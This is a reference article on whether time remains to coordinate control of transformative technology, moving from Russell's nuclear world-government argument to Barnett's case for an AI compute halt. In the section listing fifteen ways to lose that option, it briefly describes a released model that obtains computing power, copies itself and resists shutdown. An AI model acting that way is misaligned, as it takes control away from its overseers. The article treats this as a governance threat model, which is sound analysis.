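# Whether a window remains for coordinated control of transformative technology

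## What it means for a window of control to be open or closed

A *transformative technology* is one that could change the conditions of human life as deeply as industry or nuclear weapons did, for good or ill. People have argued since at least 1945 about how long there is to bring such a technology under control. That year, the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned that the atomic bomb left only a few years to act. Most of this argument has been about nuclear weapons, but the sharpest disagreement is now about artificial intelligence (AI).

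*Coordinated control* means that rival states or firms agree to limits together and can check one another's compliance. A national safety law does not qualify, because a rival abroad can ignore it. The *window of control* is the period in which people understand the danger well enough to act on it and can still impose effective limits. The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can impose effective limits, even if governments want to.

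Two neighbours dealing with running bamboo illustrate the difference between an open and a closed window. One of them plants it along the fence for privacy, and it serves him well for a year or two before shoots come up in the other garden. The neighbours can still get rid of it if they both dig, because roots left on either side will creep back under the fence, and each would like to check now and then that the other is digging. The window is open as long as digging together would remove the plant. It closes once the roots run beneath both houses, because digging up the lawns will no longer work, even if both neighbours sincerely agree to do it.

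Climate science has more precise terms for that last moment. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes the tipping level, a pressure on the climate that will bring about some consequence if it lasts long enough, from the point of no return, a state of the climate beyond which the consequence follows even if the pressure eases. Because ice sheets and oceans respond slowly, the world can exceed the tipping level and still turn back before the point of no return. A technology might likewise be on course for disaster while limits would still work. The same paper concedes that points of no return are hard to define. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) has the same worry about AI, where governments may recognise the threshold only after passing it. Barnett considers the window open if major governments would still be able to restrict AI development sufficiently should they come to think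 going further too dangerous, whether or not they want to restrict it today.

### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

The classic account of why the window may be narrow comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harms exist or will exist and can change the technology to avoid them. The *Collingridge dilemma* is that these conditions seldom hold at the same time, because a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, and hard to change by the time they are known. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 anyone could have easily changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Now the harms are plain,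 and the remedies are slow and expensive.

Technologies become harder to change as they come to depend on one another, because changing one then means changing many. There is also a political reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to the constituencies that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He thought early forecasting was hopeless, so he focused instead on keeping technology *corrigible*, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe some of his less familiar advice, such as keeping several technical options available and managing entrenchment. They also note that a system of many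 small units leaves more choices open than one of a few very large units.

Croy has a good objection to Collingridge's advice on corrigibility. Corrigibility costs money, and the advice gives no way to decide how much to spend, because a person in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy answers the objection by denying that ignorance is total. Knowledge comes by degrees, and forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. If that is right, how soon people understand a danger depends partly on how much effort they put into understanding it.

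The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding how early to act on general-purpose AI, because capabilities advance rapidly while evidence about the risks comes slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Fear of losing a competitive advantage is another reason to wait, and Chesterman (2025) observes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that it has made most states outside the European Union wary of new AI laws.

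### Why rivals race and why they want to check

That fear has a simple structure. Suppose states A and B can each hold back or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

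If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of the *race dynamic*, in which each rival keeps going because it fears the others will, though all would prefer to go slower together.

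*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a reason why the payoffs might fall in this order. It models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", ψ. If ψ is above zero, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival advances. But if ψ is 1 and the two states have equal capabilities, each has zero security however fast they advance, so going faster adds risk without making either more secure.

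But a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty may not help the players if it isn't. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 in a round if both act unsafely, but only 1 if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 0.6 and the other gets 2.4. On these payoffs alone, a treaty would not help either player, since both do better by racing. However, unsafe play also builds up risk over the whole game. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent, two safe players can expect more in total than two unsafe ones, though unsafe play still gives a player more in each round.

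Greater danger may remove the temptation to race alone. If even a successful solo race carries a fair chance of ruining the winner, the 4s in the table might fall to 2.5. A would then rather hold back, provided B does too. Both holding back is stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. Both racing is also stable, because a state that holds back alone still gets only 1. This is a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly everything of economic value, is one.

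Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) represent both games in a single model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states either pause or race, racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from that catastrophe varies relative to the value of winning safely. When the harm is low and the rivals are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. When the harm is higher, a mutual pause is also stable if each state can trust the other, and when it is very high, both pause regardless. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the model takes as given how much harm leaders believe a catastrophe would cause. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause looks limited at present, though they expect it to grow.

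*Verification*, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, serves a different purpose in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *q*, early enough for the other side to start racing again, so that the cheat gets 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from honesty once *q* exceeds one half. In the trust dilemma, nobody wants to cheat an honest partner, so verification only has to reassure each side that the other is holding back. If racing alone is worth 2.5, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a mutual race is worth only 1.25 to each side, instead of the 2 in the table, any likelihood above one-third is enough. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the more dangerous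 the race, the less perfect verification has to be. That holds only when both sides see the danger, because a government that thinks the risk is small is still in the prisoner's dilemma.

Inspectors must also detect breaches quickly, because detection deters nobody if it comes after the cheat has won. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore emphasizes checks in near-real time. With such checks, a cheat would have to finish its decisive move extremely fast, perhaps in hours.

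### A small model of the window

Three quantities are enough to put these pieces together. The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *R* be the date at which the parties accept that the danger is real, *L* the time they then need to agree on limits and build the checks, and *E* the date at which control becomes infeasible, the point of no return. At time *t* the window is open if

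max(*t*, *R*) + *L* < *E*.

The window is open if work that starts today or on the date of acceptance, whichever is later, can be finished before *E*. The date of acceptance matters because nobody builds controls against a danger they do not yet believe in.

As an example, take *R* = 2, *L* = 3 and *E* = 6, measured in years from now (*t* = 0). The parties accept the danger in year 2 and need three years to prepare the controls, which are ready in year 5, one year before *E*. The window is therefore open, but it closes in year 3 (*E* − *L*), because work that takes three years must begin before then to finish in time. This leaves the parties only one year between accepting the danger and the last useful starting date.

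If *E* = 4 and the other values stay the same, the controls still cannot be ready before year 5. The last useful starting date was year 1, a year before anyone accepted the danger, so the window never opens. This is a numerical example of Collingridge's dilemma, since *R* comes after *E* − *L*. Urgency from year 2 onwards helps only if it shortens *L*.

A year and a half gained on any one of the three quantities opens the window again.

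| Change to the closed case | *R* | *L* | *E* | Controls ready | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 4 | year 5 | one year late |
| Earlier evidence | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | year 3.5 | half a year to spare |
| Preparation | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | year 3.5 | half a year to spare |
| Delay of *E* | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | year 5 | half a year to spare |

These are interchangeable in the arithmetic, but some are politically harder than others. Researchers can look for evidence without anyone's permission. Engineers can also prepare, which here means doing part of *L* before *R*, by testing methods of inspection before any government has decided to use them. Delaying *E* is harder, because a state that slows down alone may only fall behind, and a joint slowdown needs some of the coordination that is missing.

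Rivals seldom accept a danger at the same time, so for an agreement between them *R* is the date when the slower one accepts it. Competition also lengthens *L*, because states that distrust each other haggle over every inspection. Nobody knows *E*, but delay still lowers the chance that controls will arrive in time. If *E* is equally likely to fall anywhere between year 4 and year 8, that chance is 75 percent for controls that are ready in year 5, and a further year's delay cuts it to 50 percent.

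The idea has a precedent in climate research. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, divide the time needed to react to an alert by the time left to avoid a bad outcome, and consider control lost when the ratio exceeds 1. For some tipping points, they estimate that reacting would take at least 30 years and that the time left could be near zero. Even then, they say, people might still control how fast the damage accumulates.

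The closest counterpart for AI is the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), in which conditions keep changing after the parties sign. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumed work, the faster it would reach the frozen frontier and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins but only 5.74 months two years later. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs in month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates, but they show that checks good enough at signing may not stay good enough, a possibility the simpler model leaves out.

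The main positions on windows of control differ over these quantities. Those who think the window for AI is open but closing believe that *E* is still in the future and that *L* fits in the time before it if governments start soon. Others first ask what sort of technology people should build. They want it to be rational, coordinated and decentralised, with its ownership, operation and benefits shared among many people rather than held by a few states or firms, as they are now. Those who think the window has closed, or never existed, hold that *E* has passed or that *L* was always too long. Some of them believe that competition drives technology forward whatever anyone chooses. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with a governance director at Google DeepMind, presents a milder version of that view that leaves some room for steering. Still others think control is gained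 and lost by degrees, with different deadlines for different harms, so they deny that *E* is a date at all.

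## Russell's case for acting quickly

Bertrand Russell had worked out most of his argument twenty years before the atomic bomb, but he did not yet have a deadline. He wrote *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924) in reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had attractively portrayed scientific discoveries as serving human happiness. Russell feared that science would instead add to the power of groups that were already dominant. He argued that greater control over nature would make people happier if they were rational, but that in fact they are "bundles of passions and instincts".

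Russell compared people to dogs. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is hard to find, and dogs inherit that appetite and overeat if their owners let them. People have likewise inherited a taste for power and rivalry, and industry has made it easier to indulge. Russell thought rivalry moved most prosperous, energetic people more than greed did. Two rival oil companies could make more money by combining, but that would end the contest, just as it would if two football teams took turns scoring to get more goals. Because industries were organised by nation, their rivalries had become rivalries between states.

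Russell defined acting rationally as acting in the way most likely to achieve the ends one deliberately wants. He thought that if people did this, intelligence alone would make the world "almost a paradise", because what benefits one person in the long run mostly benefits others too. Since people do not, he thought kindly impulses mattered as much as intelligence, but he saw no way to produce them. He imagined physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with benevolence, but noted that the physiologists would have to inject themselves first. He expected a world government to come only by force and to be cruel at first, but he set no deadline for it.

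### The few years after Hiroshima

Russell (1945) was writing *The Atomic Bomb* on 9 August, three days after the destruction of Hiroshima. He was partway through explaining atomic physics when he heard about Nagasaki, and he stopped the explanation there. The rest of the article, which the Glasgow newspaper *Forward* printed on 18 August, is about how to avoid a war fought with atomic weapons.

Only the United States could make atomic bombs then, but Russell assumed that the Soviet Union and the British Empire would soon start making their own. If both sides used them in the next war, he expected every large city to disappear, along with the laboratories and seats of government. Small farming communities would survive on local produce, without the skill to build another bomb. "Either war or civilization must end", he wrote, and people could choose the better outcome only in "the few years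 during which it will remain open".

Russell proposed an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all supplies of uranium, guard the ore with its own troops and take over every existing bomb and bomb factory. Russell thought nobody could resist such an authority, so wars would cease, apart perhaps from a few brief revolts. He immediately added, "But I fear all this is Utopian." Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of exterminating the other, because neither trusted the other to do the same.

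He also described two less attractive ways of establishing a single authority. The United States might use its temporary lead to force disarmament on everyone else, by war if necessary. Failing that, one power might come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace, if any civilised government survived it.

Forced disarmament clearly had to happen during the American monopoly, but the article does not explain why an authority founded by consent had to as well. Russell came closer to an explanation in a speech to the House of Lords that November, which he later reprinted in full in *Has Man a Future?* (Russell, 1961). The West could offer the Soviet Union the secret of the bomb in return for cooperation only while it was still a secret, and he expected that to be a very short time. Yet in the same speech he thought a great war unlikely within ten years, which left some time to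 build mutual understanding. He also thought the machinery of control would be easy to make once governments wanted it. In the model of the window, he expected *L* to be short and saw the main difficulty in *R*, the date at which both sides accept the danger.

### After the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but Russell did not conclude that it was too late. In 1950 he forecast that, unless something unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war. None of the three had happened by the end of 2000.

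In *The Impact of Science on Society*, Russell (1953) thought science was just beginning to transform human life, because it had been a source of economic technique for only about 150 years, while people had had writing for about 6,000. If so, the bomb was unlikely to be the last invention of its kind.

The hydrogen bomb, roughly a thousand times more powerful than the first atomic bombs, made Russell drop the idea that either side could win. In *Man's Peril*, a BBC talk heard by six or seven million people, Russell (1954) asked his listeners to think of themselves as members of a species, forget which side they were on, and consider how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for all. Much of the talk's wording went into the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which he and ten eminent scientists signed and he released in July 1955. In the talk, Russell said a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite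 likely" to end the human race, but the manifesto says only that it "might quite possibly" do so.

In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967 when he was 95, Russell said that humanity had to choose between "nothingness and conciliation, not once, but throughout future ages", so a single act could no longer settle the matter. He also thought it would be possible to hope if peace lasted another ten years. He now counted each peaceful year as a gain, whereas in 1945 he had thought each passing year used up part of the opportunity.

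### The argument in steps

Russell never set his argument out formally. Put together from these texts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Science gives people more power to do what they want, but does not make them wiser or kinder.
2. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, a major war would destroy civilisation and might end the human race.
3. As long as separate states keep their own major weapons, such a war will come sooner or later.
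4. Only a single authority with a monopoly of those weapons can prevent it.
5. The chance to create that authority peacefully will last only a few years, because the American monopoly of the bomb will not last.
6. If war ended, science could abolish poverty, lighten labour and greatly reduce disease.
7. Governments will create the authority only if they act on their common interest in survival instead of on pride, fear and hatred.

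Therefore, governments should act together, rationally and soon, to put the major weapons under one authority.

Russell's case is urgent because he claims that the monopoly will not last (premise 5). Without this premise, the argument shows that the world needs a single authority eventually, but not that it needs one soon. The promise of abundance (premise 6) gives people something to gain beyond survival. The demand for rational action comes from premise 7, and premise 1 explains why Russell thought he had to make it. He ended the 1945 article by asking people to think "freely, fearlessly, and rationally" about the new problems.

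### Would war come, and what would it do?

The claim about destruction is the easiest to defend. Russell cites a summary of a Pentagon report from 1958, which estimated that a nuclear war between the two alliances would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everybody in Britain and Western Europe. Herman Kahn, an American strategist, argued that deep shelters could save a large part of the population. Russell thought Kahn far too optimistic, though he allowed that a neutral country might just keep civilisation going. Losses on the scale of the Pentagon estimate would be enough for Russell's argument even if humanity survived, because it requires only that neither side could gain anything worth having from the war.

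It is much less certain that such a war must come. Russell based his argument that it would on false alarms. Radar had mistaken geese, and once the moon, for Soviet bombers, and by his account American bombers had set off each time before someone discovered the mistake. He argued that the chance of war on any one day was small, but that over the years war became almost certain.

Russell's argument holds if the danger stays the same. If the chance of war is *p* each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of avoiding war for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 2 percent, that chance is 36 percent over fifty years and 13 percent over a hundred. But if *p* starts at 2 percent and halves every ten years, because governments improve their safeguards or their relations, the chance that war never comes is about 67 percent. So Russell needs to show that the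 danger will not keep falling.

Russell thought the risk of nuclear war would rise as more states acquired the bomb, because the number of pairs that might quarrel grows faster than the number of states. Two nuclear powers make one pair, four make six, and six make fifteen. But this count treats Britain and France as being as likely to fight as the United States and the Soviet Union. His example of Sweden also weakens his case for world government. He cited Sweden's peace since 1814 to show that human nature does not require war, but Sweden kept that peace without a world government. A group of Nobel laureates whose 1955 appeal he reprints conceded that fear of the weapons was keeping the peace for the moment, though they did not expect this to last.

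Russell also saw no reason to doubt the novelist C. P. Snow, who had said that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years. Nobody used one in war during that time. That counts against Snow's certainty, but only weakly against a lower risk. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of ten years without nuclear use in war would still be 82 percent.

A steady yearly risk also gives a different reason to hurry than a closing window does. At 2 percent a year, putting off a remedy for five years carries nearly a 10 percent chance of war, whether the delay begins in the first year or the fortieth. Acting sooner is always better, but there is no date after which starting becomes useless. Russell was left with this kind of urgency after 1949.

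### Is a single authority necessary, and was the time short?

Russell had little faith in agreements that only banned weapons. In 1945 he told the Lords that a state planning for war would lose more by obeying a ban than by breaking it. In *Man's Peril* he added that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime. Scientists from the Pugwash movement, which grew out of the manifesto, estimated in 1958 that a major industrial power would need less than a year to begin accumulating atomic weapons again.

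A world government could not abolish that knowledge either. But it would keep weapons while everyone else had none, so it could stop a rebel state before the rebel built any, provided inspectors discovered the rebellion early. The same estimate can also support a ban, because even a few months' warning is far better than the four minutes Russell thought Britain could expect in 1961. He and the other signatories of the manifesto accepted part of this point, since they welcomed disarmament as a first step that would reduce the fear of sudden attack.

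Russell was right that the American atomic monopoly would be short. It lasted four years, but some of his later reasoning suggests that those were not the best years for an agreement. In 1961 he wanted international control of missiles sent into space. He regretted the Soviet lead there because it made agreement harder, and he hoped that the two countries would soon be equal. By that reasoning, the American monopoly made control harder to negotiate, although it made control easier to impose. Russell thought that Stalin's government had rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, partly because the West could almost always outvote the Soviet Union in the United Nations.

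A better reason for thinking that the early years were valuable is that there was little to hide. By 1961 Russell admitted that a government could easily hide its existing bombs from inspectors. An authority founded in 1946 would have had only a small American stockpile to take over. Each later year made it harder to be sure that a state had given up everything, even when it made the rivals more equal. Russell's deadline depends on which of these effects was stronger, but he did not compare them.

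### Would governments act rationally, and what would they gain?

The bomb ought to have made agreement easier than it seemed in 1924. Cooperation now requires less kindness, because even someone who cares nothing for foreigners wants to survive. Russell relied on this reasoning when he told the House of Lords that the Russians were surely intelligent enough to see that a nuclear war would destroy them too.

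Russell's later writing is less confident. He listed pride, suspicion, fear and love of power as the passions that kept governments from agreeing, yet he thought only an awareness of the horror of nuclear war could change the negotiators' minds, and that awareness is hard to separate from fear. He wrote that the great powers were in much the same condition as a donkey he once kept. When its outhouse caught fire, the donkey was too terrified to move, and several strong men had to drag it out.

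Even two sensible governments might fail to agree. In *Man's Peril*, Russell compares them with duellists who both want to call off the fight but cannot say so without looking like cowards. Their friends have to propose terms that both can accept at the same moment. Russell wanted neutral states to act as the friends, starting with a commission of neutral experts who would report on what a hydrogen-bomb war would do. Each great power would then say whether it agreed with the findings. This is the trust dilemma again, in which each side would hold back if it could be sure of the other, and making either side more intelligent does not solve it. This explains the difficulty better than Russell's more frequent complaint that statesmen are mad.

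As for abundance, Russell pointed out in 1961 that the Cold War nations were spending £30 billion a year on arms while more than half the world was undernourished. (He converted this to £570,000 a minute, which is ten times too high.) Disarmament would free the money, but it would not determine who received it. In 1924, he had argued that people used the gains from science first to increase the population, then to live more comfortably and finally to fight. Ending war would rule out only the last of these uses, so he also needed institutions to share the gains.

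### How his world government would work

Russell sketched a constitution for a world government in 1961 to show that one was possible, and he said he was not predicting it. He counted something as a world government only if it controlled all serious armed force. States would keep only the forces they needed for internal police work, and inspectors would check that they had disarmed.

Russell worried most that national contingents in an international army might go over to their own governments in a crisis. The world authority would therefore recruit its soldiers directly in every country and mix nationalities within each large unit. Where possible, it would give the highest commands to people from small countries that could not hope to rule the world.

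States would belong to federations of roughly equal population. Russell suggested nine, among them China, Latin America, and the United States with Canada, and admitted that Yugoslavia, Israel, South Africa and Korea did not fit. Each federation would send members to a world legislature in proportion to its population. No treaty would be valid until the legislature confirmed it. The legislature could also revise old treaties and object to violently nationalist teaching in schools. States would run their other affairs themselves unless they risked a war or broke the constitution.

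Under Russell's plan, if a state began to build bombs in secret, inspectors would report it, and the executive, which answers to the legislature, would declare a violation. Russell expected the world army to crush any rebellion within days, since the country would have little more than a police force. A world court would have the same authority as national courts, and a new criminal law would apply to individuals whose crimes were popular in their own countries.

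The authority would also own essential raw materials such as oil and uranium. It would distribute them justly and according to each country's ability to use them, and would help countries that lacked this ability to develop it. Russell wanted living standards in poor countries to rise to those of the richest Western ones, because he thought inequality would produce envy on one side and oppression on the other.

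Russell believed that technology had made government on this scale practical. An army with its baggage needed about three months to travel the 1,500-mile Persian road from Sardis to Susa, so rebels at the far end had plenty of time to prepare. By his time, aircraft could move an army anywhere in days, and missiles were even faster.

The most serious objection is that the commander of the world army might make himself emperor. Russell replied that every state faces the same danger and that the leading countries had kept their generals under control. One of his examples was Stalin, who had no difficulty having generals executed. That example shows that a civilian can control an army, but the civilian may himself be a tyrant. A world dictator would also lack the foreign rivals who may eventually defeat a national one.

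Russell also thought that having no foreign enemies would weaken loyalty to a world government, because people are most loyal to a government when they share an enemy. Schools would have to remind them of poverty, disease and the danger of another war instead. He accepted that Communist countries would fear a world government that froze the existing division of the world, and his only response was to ask for more tolerance between different systems.

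Russell now said only that the voluntary pooling of armed forces might seem "a distant and Utopian prospect", no longer that it was one. He noted that some practical politicians disagreed. Harold Macmillan, then Britain's Minister of Defence, had told Parliament in 1955 that disarmament needed a supranational authority and that it would be none the worse for resembling a world government.

### What he wanted done first

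Russell wanted negotiators to begin with a declaration rather than a world constitution. The United States, the Soviet Union and as many other countries as possible would state that a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone and would achieve nothing that any of them wanted. He thought neutral countries should take the lead, because neither side could easily refuse to sign.

For two years after that, both sides would avoid provocations such as Soviet interference with West Berlin or American intervention in Cuba, and United Nations observers would judge what counted as a provocation. During this pause, a committee of four Western, four Eastern and four neutral members would propose settlements. The committee would only give advice, and its proposals as a whole could give neither side a net gain, because the other side would then reject them. Russell hoped the committee might slowly gain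 enough moral authority to prepare the way for a world government. He wanted Britain to leave NATO and join the neutrals, where he thought it could do more for peace.

Disarmament would begin with an end to nuclear tests, followed by an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Ending their manufacture would be harder because it would require thorough inspection. Inspectors could not expect to find hidden bombs, so Russell suggested that they look for the means of delivering them. Fixed launching sites are easy to detect, and he thought that a government could not easily build a missile submarine in secret.

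## The case that the window for AI is open but closing

Russell wanted inspectors to look for launching sites because they are harder to hide than bombs, and Barnett relies on much the same idea in *The Closing Window*. A finished AI model is a file that fits on a single disk, and nobody could search the whole world for it. But the most capable models are trained in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find these data centres.

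Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. In this paper he asks whether governments could still impose a halt, without arguing that they should do so now. He thinks they could today but may soon lose the ability. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability *capability restraint* and says that safe development depends on it, along with progress in safety techniques and good estimates of risk.

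### What governments would have to be able to do

In Barnett's version of a halt, states would ban training runs above a set amount of *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to produce a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To enforce the ban, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went there too. Equipment in the data centres would show whether anyone was using the chips for a banned run. States would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, or that makes it easier to spread one training run over many small sites. Each state would let its rivals check that it was complying.

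People could keep using the AI they already had. Governments that only wanted to slow AI down, or to require certain safety techniques, would need most of the same tools, because they would also need to know what was happening inside the data centres. Barnett admits that these tools would matter much less to a government content to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

The plan targets training because training is far easier to watch than use. Developers may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, but only a few to run it. To control the use of a dangerous model, a government would therefore have to watch very small clusters everywhere. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because the developer could easily keep a copy. A model consists of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Training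 leaves many copies of them on different machines, and the weights of the largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

So governments have to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which Barnett defines broadly as one that could cause a catastrophe directly, do enough AI research to produce a model that could, or be modified to do either. This brings the deadline forward, perhaps by years, because AI might automate research well before it could kill millions of people. The deadline is also harder to recognise, because a model that speeds up research looks like a useful product, and nobody knows how to measure in advance whether the speedup would be enough to be dangerous.

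### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take the option away, and rates how hard it would be to reverse each of them.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Distributed training improves; research limits fail | |
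| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; its weights get out; a model that can survive on its own gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

If states stopped trusting the equipment that monitors chips, they could still switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett therefore counts that failure as reversible, though everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Widely scattered chips would be much harder to gather up again. New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a few factories make the best chips, and Barnett thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make them without such factories.

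Limits on training fail if developers no longer need large clusters. Distributed training would let them combine many small clusters for one big run, and better algorithms would let them reach the same capability with less compute. They might also get dangerous results from a modest model by letting it work longer on each problem (inference scaling). Limits on research are meant to slow all of this. Barnett is somewhat reassured that few people can advance the frontier, since a government could hardly recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. This would no longer reassure him if AI could do the research itself.

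All three failures involving dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. The worst is the release of a model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new machines and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses disabling electronics with nuclear-style electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, but he doubts even this would be enough.

The political failures would stop governments from using an ability they still had. Investors are already spending on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and companies can lobby against limits or use their own AI to persuade the public. A war between the United States and China would rule out even basic talks. But Barnett notes that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI.

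These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and "reversible" is the one most likely to mislead, because governments can reverse these failures only if they act in time. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind the following year, but by then someone may have trained a dangerous model. By Barnett's account, eight of the other fourteen failures he lists could lead directly to the training of such a model.

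He also gives no probabilities, and a list of ways governments could lose control does not show that they are losing it. To tell whether they are, we need to know how fast the chips are spreading and how fast training is getting cheaper.

### Where the chips are

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated, the opposite of what Barnett fears. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Chip-making is even more concentrated. A Hudson Institute paper arguing for American dominance in AI quotes an Institute for Progress estimate that puts the 2026 output of China's Huawei at only 1 to 2 percent of American production, measured in computing power. A treaty that started today would have to cover few large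 owners and even fewer manufacturers.

Barnett replies that the share matters less than the absolute number. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A correction Epoch AI made to its data in April 2026 implies a world total of roughly 20 million. If so, the 29 percent that the five companies did not own came to almost 6 million, far more than anyone would need for a large secret training run.

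The total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total ever sold soon grows at about the same rate. So if governments start tracking new chips a year later, about 2.5 times as much untracked computing power will already have been sold. This is the clearest evidence that the window is closing, because it does not depend on guesses about what future AI will be able to do.

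Smuggling gives some idea of how well governments track chips now. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). More recently, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes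 by which restricted chips probably still reach users in China.

American officials may not know where a smuggled chip is, but if it is in a large Chinese data centre, the Chinese government could easily find and declare it. China would then have to convince the United States that it had declared all its chips, and there are no reliable sales records of smuggled chips to check the declaration against. The United States might have a similar problem with chips in its own military data centres.

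### How fast a compute limit wears out

Algorithmic progress threatens the plan even if chip smuggling stops. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and governments leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and in a real training run it might average 40 percent of that. Sixteen would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or about 2 × 10²³ in a year. The model therefore needs about 500 times as much computation as the small cluster can perform in a year. If progress cuts the requirement by a factor of *g* each year, the gap closes after ln 500 / ln *g* years.

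The table also shows how long the requirement would take to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of its starting value. The treaty proposal described below sets its legal limit at that level, so a dangerous model could then be trained without exceeding the limit.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 chips can train it in a year |
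|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The limit on small clusters would last nearly six years at the slowest rate Barnett cites, which is enough time to negotiate something better, but only eighteen months at the fastest. The fastest rate is his MIRI colleague Aaron Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. This rate might fall if the leading companies stopped, since there would be less to catch up with.

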